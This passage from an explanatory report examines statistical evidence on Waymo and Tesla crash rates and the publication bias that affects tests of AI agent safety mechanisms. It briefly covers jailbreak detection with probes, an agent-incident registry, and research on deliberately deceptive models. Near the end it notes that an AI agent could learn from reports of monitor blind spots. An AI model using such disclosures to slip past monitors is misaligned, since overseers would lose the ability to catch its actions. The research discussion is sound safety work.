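The other correction is for place. Robotaxis spend much of their time in dense districts, where human drivers crash more, so since October 2024 Waymo has weighted the human rate by where its cars drive. This weighting raised the human injury rate from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles, or 29%, according to Waymo's release notes (2025).

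The next table removes each correction in turn, assuming that the 29% still holds.

| Human benchmark | Expected injury crashes | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 1,024 | 82% |
| Without matching by place | 794 | 77% |
| Without the correction for unreported crashes | 696 | 74% |
| Without either | 540 | 66% |

Both corrections are reasonable, and the gap is large without them. It would disappear only if the published benchmark were 5.6 times too high.

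San Francisco accounts for 54% of the expected human injury crashes but only 30% of the miles, so its human crash rate is worth checking against an outside study. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), calculated human injury-crash rates for whole urban areas from 2021 to 2024. The last column below divides those rates by 0.68 to allow for unreported crashes, as Waymo does.

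| Area | Waymo's human benchmark, per million miles | IIHS human rate with the same correction |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.96 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 2.54 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.09 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.87 |

The two sources agree closely in Phoenix and Los Angeles but differ by a factor of 3.6 in San Francisco. With the lower San Francisco rate, Waymo's overall reduction would be 71%. That figure is probably too low, because the IIHS rate includes suburbs, while Waymo's benchmark gives most weight to the streets its cars use most. Still, much of the headline figure depends on how well the benchmark matches Waymo's driving in San Francisco. Outsiders can test the match because Waymo publishes its mileage for every cell of about half a square mile.

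### Which crashes count

Until June 2025, driverless-car companies had to report almost any contact to the federal regulator, including a scraped undercarriage. People usually report only crashes that cause an injury or more than about $1,000 of damage, and often don't report even those. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered "yes", "maybe" or "no", and counted the crashes marked "yes" or "maybe".

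The data cover about 50 million driverless Waymo miles through December 2024. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles.

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported crashes on public roads | 372 | 7.44 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

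The same cars on the same roads can therefore look much worse or much better than human drivers. The first row is unfair because it compares scrapes with police-reported crashes. The middle row is the study's result, with an interval of 60% to 75% lower than for human drivers. That result depends on judgment, but the judgments agree with the federal reports, which mention police involvement in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest.

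In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35%. That figure comes from 25 crashes, so its interval runs from about 4% to 58%. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that it may reflect inconsistent police reporting. The data on human drivers support this, since injury crashes make up 53% of their police-reported crashes in San Francisco but only 29% in Phoenix, as one would expect if San Francisco's records lacked many minor crashes. For injury crashes alone, the study found a 76% reduction in San Francisco, though from only about five Waymo crashes.

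The study also shows that a large total can reveal little about a small category. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but this estimate was based on three crashes, and the interval ran from 62% lower to 269% higher. Waymo's current data contain nine cyclist injury crashes, compared with 65 expected.

IIHS is much more independent than the judges in the earlier cases, but it isn't fully independent of Waymo. Its mileage figures come from Waymo, and Teoh and Kidd wrote a checklist for such studies with several Waymo researchers, who use it to defend their methods.

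### Objections to the comparison

Critics argue that the average driver is too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating that standard does not make a car "safe". Waymo replies that it is measuring how its cars change the present level of harm, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. If removing bad driving halved the human injury rate (an invented figure), Waymo's reduction against that lower rate would be 64%.

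Waymo can also be compared with people driving newer cars. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25.3 million miles, found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers in general. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the figure was 90% against drivers of the latest vehicles. The age of the cars people drive therefore explains little of the gap.

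Robotaxis also drive empty between passengers, so fewer people are aboard to be hurt. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample, 31 had nobody inside. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show how much of the injury reduction comes from empty seats.

Differences in road speed are harder to adjust for. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. None happened on roads with limits above 45, compared with at least a fifth of the human crashes. Leaving out freeways does not remove this difference, and matching by place may not either, because a half-square-mile cell can contain both a fast main road and quiet side streets. If Waymo's cars keep to slower streets,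 some of the reduction in severe crashes comes from the route rather than the driving. Neither Waymo nor IIHS has human mileage by speed limit, so they cannot measure this effect.

Time of day may bias the comparison the other way, against Waymo. Crash rates are higher late at night, and 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night than people do, a benchmark that ignores time of day makes them look less safe than they are.

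### What the mileage supports about deaths

Deaths are so rare that even Waymo's exposure is barely enough. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a news article about their work, gives the human rate they used as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The calculation is the one behind the rule of three, with a mile as the unit of exposure:

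(1 − 0.0000000109)^n = 0.05, which gives n = 3.00 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles

A fleet that drives 275 million miles without a death has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two to 578 million. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before cars went on sale, because the fleets of the time would have needed decades or centuries to drive that far. Waymo reached nearly 275 million miles by carrying passengers.

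Waymo's 271.3 million miles fall just short of the threshold, but the number of deaths matters more than the shortfall. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports on driverless cars from July 2021 to December 2024. Waymo does not list deaths separately for the later period. Its category for serious injury or death contains three crashes, so at most three were fatal, unless a police report was still missing when Waymo compiled the data.

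| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 2.86 |

The IIHS data are a closer match for these bounds than the figure of 1.09. That figure is based on deaths across the whole country, freeways included, while Waymo counts its own vehicles in fatal crashes on city streets. The IIHS data show 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, Waymo would have had about six fatal crashes.

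The record would put Waymo below the human rate if no more than one of the three crashes was fatal. If two or three were, Waymo's rate could still equal the human one. Waymo itself considers its mileage too small to draw a conclusion about deaths.

Waymo also cites a simulation of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes human drivers cause, but it can't reveal fatal mistakes that only a machine would make, because the sample includes no such crashes.

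### New software, new cities and freeways

Waymo's total combines miles from every software version it has run. As with the model upgrades in the ledger of 118 failures, an old version's miles are evidence about a new version only if the two behave alike. But many of the miles are recent. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by December 2025, so 37% of the total comes from the first half of 2026, at about 3.9 million miles a week.

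At that pace, Waymo can quickly detect a version that crashes as often as people do. Over ten million miles, which the whole fleet drives in less than three weeks, it would expect about seven injury crashes at its past rate and 38 at the human rate. Smaller increases are harder to detect, since a version with twice the injury-crash rate of the last would average 13 but have ten or fewer about one time in five. For serious injuries, ten million miles are too few even to detect a version no safer than a human driver, because such a version would have no serious-injury crashes 12% of the time.

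Waymo's safety is also hard to judge in new cities. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta, where its cars have driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would average about two such crashes over that distance and would have none 15% of the time. The injury reduction also varies between cities, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, so the average is an uncertain guide to the next city.

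The record provides no injury rate for freeways, because Waymo limits the comparison to surface streets until it has more freeway miles. The IIHS study doesn't provide one either, because Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways in the years it covers. A low injury rate on surface streets is weak evidence of safety on freeways, where cars travel much faster and a mistake can do more harm.

### Tesla's figures

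Tesla publishes statistics for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a system that steers, brakes and accelerates while a person watches and must be ready to take over. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) reports about 5.1 million miles per major collision with the system on, compared with 0.7 million for a US benchmark. For minor collisions, the figures are 1.5 million and 0.23 million. Tesla concludes that the system is about seven times safer than an average driver. But the figures reflect the software and the person together, and they leave out collisions that the driver prevented. Drivers also choose when to switch the system on, and may drive themselves where they expect trouble.

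The Tesla miles come from non-highway driving worldwide, while the benchmark is American. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* notes that companies generally compare themselves with average driving, not with similar vehicles or drivers. An outsider would need Tesla's miles and collisions by place and road type to make the corrections Waymo makes. Data on near misses and hard braking would also help, since they could show how often the driver steps in to prevent a crash. Tesla's seven-to-one ratio is larger than Waymo's, but it is much weaker evidence and does not apply to a car with nobody at the wheel.

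### What mandatory reporting adds

Waymo's crash counts come from reports that US law requires. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has ordered companies to report crashes that happen while an automated system is driving or within 30 seconds of its use. They must report every such crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag, and NHTSA can investigate if the reports look inconsistent. A company could still break the law, but it can't use its own definitions to quietly leave out an injury crash. OpenAI, by contrast, could decide which of its agents' incidents to publish.

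The reports also let outsiders check the count, because Waymo lists the federal report number of every crash and the categories it assigned. In October 2024, Waymo thanked two outside readers whose questions had led to some of its changes that month. In the same release, it began counting crashes in which someone reported an injury of unknown severity, which added four earlier crashes to the injury total.

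The law requires companies to report crashes but not miles, so the reports alone are not enough to calculate a crash rate. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues identified 41 driverless crashes by Cruise, a former rival, that people might have reported to the police, but could not calculate a rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. This method cannot show which company is safer, because a company with twice as many crashes of every type as another would have the same mix.

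Changes to reporting rules can also make crash counts from different periods hard to compare. In June 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many crashes with under $1,000 of damage, but kept the requirement for crashes that involve one vehicle or in which the automated car hits something. A fall in reports after that date is therefore not evidence of safer driving. Waymo stopped comparing its property-damage crashes with human ones because no human crash data are collected under the same rule. The change did not affect Waymo's injury and airbag counts.

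The reports are also hard to use. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, and nearly all the written accounts had passages blacked out. They recommend that NHTSA keep one record per crash and require companies to report mileage by month, place and type of operation.

Even then, the system would cover only crashes. The Verge Today (2026) describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and notes that such delays rarely appear in the federal data. A delay like that could lead to a death without adding to the crash counts.

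## What is lost when null results stay unpublished

The law requires Waymo to report its crashes, but the public record on other AI agents depends mostly on what companies, researchers and journalists choose to publish. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, gathered 487 records of failures, attacks and demonstrated weaknesses that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They warn that people seldom report safety mechanisms that worked. Readers therefore can't use the registry to determine how often agents fail or how well any mechanism protects against failure.

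Suppose, with invented figures, that one mechanism stops 990 of 1,000 dangerous actions and another stops 10 of 20. Each fails ten times, and those failures could end up in the registry. If they all did, a reader would see ten records for each mechanism and couldn't tell that the first stops 99% of dangerous actions and the second only half. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources include nothing about whether a safety mechanism held.

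The records on human approval have the same problem. The table covers generative AI agents that acted themselves and shows how many records involved actual harm.

| How the event became public | Agents that needed approval | Fully autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 1 of 1 | 17 of 17 |
| Failure without an attacker | 1 of 1 | 13 of 16 |
| Weakness reported to the vendor | 0 of 13 | 1 of 20 |
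| Research demonstration | 0 of 10 | 1 of 6 |
| Total | 2 of 25 (8%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

The totals are weak evidence that approval prevents most harm, because 23 of the 25 records on agents that needed approval are reported weaknesses or demonstrations, which rarely involve harm for any kind of agent. The other two records both involved harm. If a person refuses a dangerous action and nothing happens, the case is unlikely to enter the registry.

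Kumar and colleagues follow the example of NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation and warn that their counts cannot be used to measure how often incidents occur. They do so even though they work for a company that sells agent-security products, which gave them a commercial reason to present the counts as a measure of risk.

### Forty tests of a useless mechanism

Published tests tend to make safety mechanisms look better than they are, because a developer has more reason to write about a mechanism that worked than about one that made no difference. A registry of failures can have the opposite effect.

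Suppose 40 developers each test a mechanism that does nothing. Each compares 100 runs with it and 100 without, and declares success if chance would produce an improvement that large less than 5% of the time. On average, two of the 40 will declare success by luck. If only those two publish, readers will see two successes and none of the 38 null results.

A reader who thought these were the only two tests would put the probability of two lucky results at 1 in 400. With 40 tests, the probability of at least two lucky results is 60%. Both articles would also report that a useless mechanism had cut failures roughly in half. If the agents fail in about 10% of runs, a test this small succeeds only when the gap is at least about seven failures, such as 13 without the mechanism and 6 with it.

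In 1979, Robert Rosenthal described a worst case in which journals are full of the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, while the other 95% stay in researchers' drawers. He named this the file drawer problem (Sparks, 2009, *Prying Open the File Drawer*).

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues compared journal articles on 74 trials with reviews by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had received the results of all of them.

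| FDA's judgment | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |
| Total | 48 | 3 | 23 | 74 |

Of the 51 trials published in journals, 48 (94%) looked positive, while the FDA judged 38 of all 74 trials (51%) positive. The drugs also looked 32% more effective in the journals than in the full data. Missing trials explain only part of these differences, since 11 of the published trials looked better in print than in the FDA's files. If the journals had presented those 11 accurately, 73% of the published trials would have looked positive.

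Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found a similar gap in psychology by looking at registered reports, which journals accept based on the study plan, before anyone knows the results. They found that 96% of 152 ordinary articles supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of 71 registered reports. Some of the difference may arise because researchers choose registered reports for riskier ideas.

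Nobody can yet make the FDA comparison for agent safety mechanisms, because no outsider appears to have a full list of the tests that developers have run.

### Null results on agents' instruction files

Some researchers do publish null results on AI agents. Several of these results concern instruction files, such as AGENTS.md, which give a coding agent rules at the start of a session.

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran 1,650 sessions of Claude Code to find out whether the layout of a configuration file affects how well the agent follows it. Each file told the agent to put a particular comment at the start of every function (a named block of code) it wrote or changed. McMillan varied four features of the layout, with 50 sessions for each combination tested. The main comparisons used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on one project.

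| Feature | Versions | Share of functions with the comment | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of file | 25, 100, 250, 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% | 0.16 |
| Position of the rule | Five places, top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% | 0.83 |
| Number of files | One, two, four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% | 0.19 |
| A second file contradicts the rule | No, yes | 63.7%, 64.1% | 0.76 |

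None of the four features had a significant effect, but having the file at all had a very large effect. The agent added the comment to 67.7% of 529 functions with the file and to none of 524 in the matching condition without it. A reader who remembered only the null results could wrongly conclude that written instructions do nothing.

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether instruction files help agents complete tasks. They ran four agents on 300 tasks from popular projects, and on 138 tasks from 12 less popular projects whose developers had already written such files. Files generated by a language model lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the first set and 2 points on the second. Files written by developers raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was significant, but the generated files raised the cost of a task by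 20% on the first set and 23% on the second.

The agents had not ignored the files, since they used one software tool 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. The files may have added little because the projects already had other documentation. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted that documentation, the generated files improved performance by 2.7% on average, in a test that left out Claude Code.

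Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, who published his own replays in which fixes made no difference, describes the evidence on written rules as mixed. Neither of these two larger studies measured safety events. A rule against deleting databases could be worth having even if it never helped an agent finish a task, so these null results are not a reason to remove it.

### How to tell whether a null result is informative

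Equivalence testing is a formal way to tell an informative null result from an inconclusive one. Before looking at the data, the researcher chooses the smallest effect that would matter. The researcher then calculates a confidence interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies closer to zero than that effect, the test has ruled out any effect large enough to matter. The standard method, two one-sided tests at the 5% level, uses a 90% interval, but the table uses the stricter 95% interval.

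| Comparison | Difference, in points | Approximate 95% interval | Rules out 10 points? | Rules out 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated file or none, 300 tasks | −0.5 | −4.6 to +3.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Generated file or none, 138 tasks | −2 | −7.6 to +3.9 | Yes | No |
| Developers' file or none, 138 tasks | +2.4 | −3.4 to +8.1 | Yes | No |
| Contradicting file or none | +0.3 | −3.8 to +4.5 | Yes | Yes |
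| Rule at bottom or top of file | −5.9 | −11.9 to +0.1 | No | No |
| Four files or one | −6.0 | −12.1 to +0.1 | No | No |

The intervals come from the published rates, standard errors and p-values. The first three are probably a little too wide, because they aren't adjusted for the agents attempting the same tasks with and without a file. The other three are too narrow, because they are calculated as if every function were independent, when each session produced about ten. If outcomes within a session had a correlation of 0.1, the interval for the contradicting file would reach about six points and no longer rule out a five-point effect.

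The results on position and number of files allow a drop of up to 12 points, because the largest observed differences were about six points and the interval extends about six more on either side. McMillan writes that the results rule out effects above about six points, but this counts only half the width of the interval and leaves out the observed difference.

McMillan also reports Bayes factors for length and contradiction. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were about 19 times as probable if a contradicting file had no effect as under McMillan's alternative hypothesis. The same ratio for length was about 10. The length test was for a steady trend, so it is weak evidence against compliance rising with length and then falling, as it did in these sessions.

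The smallest effect that matters depends on how common the outcome is. A threshold of ten percentage points may be sensible when agents complete half their tasks. It would be useless for a safety event that occurs in 1% of runs, because even a mechanism that prevented every event would change the rate by only one point. If a mechanism has no effect, an 80% chance of showing that it changes a 1% rate by less than half a point requires about 6,800 runs in each arm, compared with 4,700 to detect a halving of the same rate.

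An interval can also be narrow because the tasks were uninformative. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents*, Khatri (2026) tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on up to 17 tasks, with no instruction file, the full file, or a set of reference files to consult. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without a file and 55.6% in each of the other two conditions. The intervals ruled out differences of ten points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex. But in Khatri's simulations, a study of this size would detect a 30-point effect only 57% of the time.

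This happened because most tasks passed every time or failed every time, whatever files the agent had. Khatri calculated the intervals by resampling the tasks, which produces very little variation when most outcomes never change. If no outcome had changed across 15 tasks, the interval would have had zero width, even though a file could still change the outcome of up to 18% of similar tasks. Khatri accepts that the study lacks the power for a firm claim of equivalence, and estimates that detecting a ten-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks.

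Choosing tasks of medium difficulty helps, but they have to be chosen separately for each agent. Of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted, six had mixed results for one agent while the other always passed or always failed.

### Pooling small clean logs

Publishing small results lets other people combine them. If 30 developers each publish a log of 100 runs without a safety event, each log alone gives an upper bound of about 3% on the event rate. Together the logs contain 3,000 clean runs, and the bound falls to 0.1%.

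This calculation assumes that the developers define safety events in the same way, run comparable agents on comparable tasks and find every event. It also assumes that the runs are independent. If runs by the same developer had a correlation of only 0.01, the 3,000 runs would provide as much information as about 1,500 independent runs, and the bound would be 0.2%. The bound could be higher if all 30 developers used the same model, since their agents would share its faults.

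Developers must publish their logs whether or not they are clean. Suppose 30 developers each log 100 runs, and the true event rate is 1%. Each log has a 37% chance of containing no events, so about 11 developers would have clean logs. If only those 11 published, readers would see 1,100 clean runs and calculate an upper bound of 0.27%, far below the true rate. If all 30 published, readers would see about 30 events in 3,000 runs and estimate the rate correctly.

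The pooled bound applies to the average rate across the developers. If 29 had a rate of zero and one had a rate of 3%, the average would be 0.1%, but a customer of that one developer would face a risk 30 times the pooled bound. Pooling is therefore more useful for judging a common type of mechanism than for vouching for one company. Thirty accounts like Meiklejohn's, each reporting no unique catches in a hundred runs of a similar merge check, would be much better evidence about such checks than his alone.

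### DeepMind's tests of sparse autoencoders

Null results from different kinds of test can also add up. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published disappointing results on sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks used to study what happens inside language models. A sparse autoencoder describes a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. Researchers hoped each feature would correspond to a concept people could understand.

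The team tested whether these features could help detect harmful requests, including some that used types of jailbreaks missing from the training data. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The team compared the features with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity.

The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. Given a random harmful request and a random harmless one, it scored the harmful one higher about 99.9% of the time. A classifier using a single feature from the autoencoder could not fit the training data. Classifiers using about 20 features could, but they did worse than the probe on new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

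The team deprioritized research on improving sparse autoencoders and turned to other work, such as studying models built to be deceptive. It kept the autoencoders as a tool, partly because they had exposed a flaw in the team's data: only the harmless examples contained questions.

Smith and colleagues say their own results alone would not have justified this change. They also relied on negative results that other groups had published on related uses, including making models forget information and steering their output. If those groups had not published them, the DeepMind team would have had much less reason to change course and might have spent longer on the same approach.

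Publication also let others dispute what the test showed. The researcher Sam Marks argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not beat a linear probe at this task, so the result was weak evidence about whether the features matched real concepts, though he still thought the experiment was valuable. A member of the team replied that a useful tool should detect harmful intent, and that several other failures had contributed to the decision.

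Kantamneni and Engels (2025), who had tested similar probes shortly before, noted "surprisingly few negative results" on whether sparse autoencoders help with practical tasks. A year later, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, cited a growing number. They built an artificial test with known true features and found that three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of them, even though the same designs had scored well on the usual measure of how accurately they reproduced the original activity. The DeepMind report may have encouraged this kind of work, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

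### Objections to publishing null results

Publishing weak null results can mislead people. A busy reader may take "no significant effect" to mean "instruction files don't work", although the data from Gloaguen and colleagues are consistent with developers' files raising success by eight points. The best protection is to state what the test could have detected. McMillan reports a 99% chance of detecting a ten-point effect of the rule's position, but only a 70% chance for the file's length, so readers can give the two results different weight. Leaving weak null results unpublished would not solve the problem, because small studies with lucky positive results would still appear.

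Disclosure can also help attackers, who can learn what to try from a report that a monitor misses a certain kind of attack. An AI agent might learn from it too. This risk justifies withholding the details until the developer has fixed the weakness, but it is a poor reason to hide that the test took place, how many runs it had or how small an effect it could have detected. The risk hardly applies to a mechanism that the developer has already removed because it did nothing.

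Security researchers already work this way. Kumar and colleagues built a registry of 487 records, and its largest group, with 199 records, consists mainly of weaknesses that people reported to the vendor. The registry includes only short excerpts and no new attack code, though Kumar and colleagues accept that this reduces the danger without removing it. A delay should have an end date, or a developer could postpone publishing an embarrassing result indefinitely.

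The lack of reward is harder to overcome. Writing up a failed test takes time, and a company that sells a safety mechanism may lose customers by publishing the failure. Researchers sometimes get credit for publishing negative results, but such credit matters less to a company with a product to sell. The editors of the forum that carried the DeepMind report featured it partly because it contained negative results. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes promising results that repeatedly vanished when the researchers compared them with stronger alternatives, and concludes that "a rigorous negative is still an important contribution".

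With advance registration, the developer publishes the outcome to measure, the smallest effect that matters, the number of runs and a date for the results before the test begins. If the date passes without a report, outsiders know that a result is missing, even if the developer has little enthusiasm for publishing it. They can also check whether the developer changed which outcome it measured after seeing the data.

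Evidence from medicine suggests that such rules can help. Medical journals began requiring trials to be registered in 2005, and a 2007 US law required their results to be reported. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the antidepressant study with 30 trials of four newer drugs. By their count, the share of negative trials that journals reported accurately rose from 11% for the older drugs to 47% for the newer ones. The 47% represents 7 of 15 trials, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 21% to 73%. The newer trials were also about three times as large, which may have affected whether they were published.

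All eight negative trials with a registry number were published in journals, although the articles reported significant results for two of them where the FDA had found none. Five negative trials of the drug vilazodone had no registry number, and none were published in a journal. The numbers are small, and the trials also differed in company and date, so registration may not fully explain the difference in publication.

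A developer could still evade a registration rule by testing a mechanism privately and registering only the tests it expected to succeed. Turner and colleagues could find the missing antidepressant trials because drug companies had to send every result to the FDA to get a drug approved. To make the same check on AI agents, an outsider would need a list of all the tests a developer had run, including unregistered ones.
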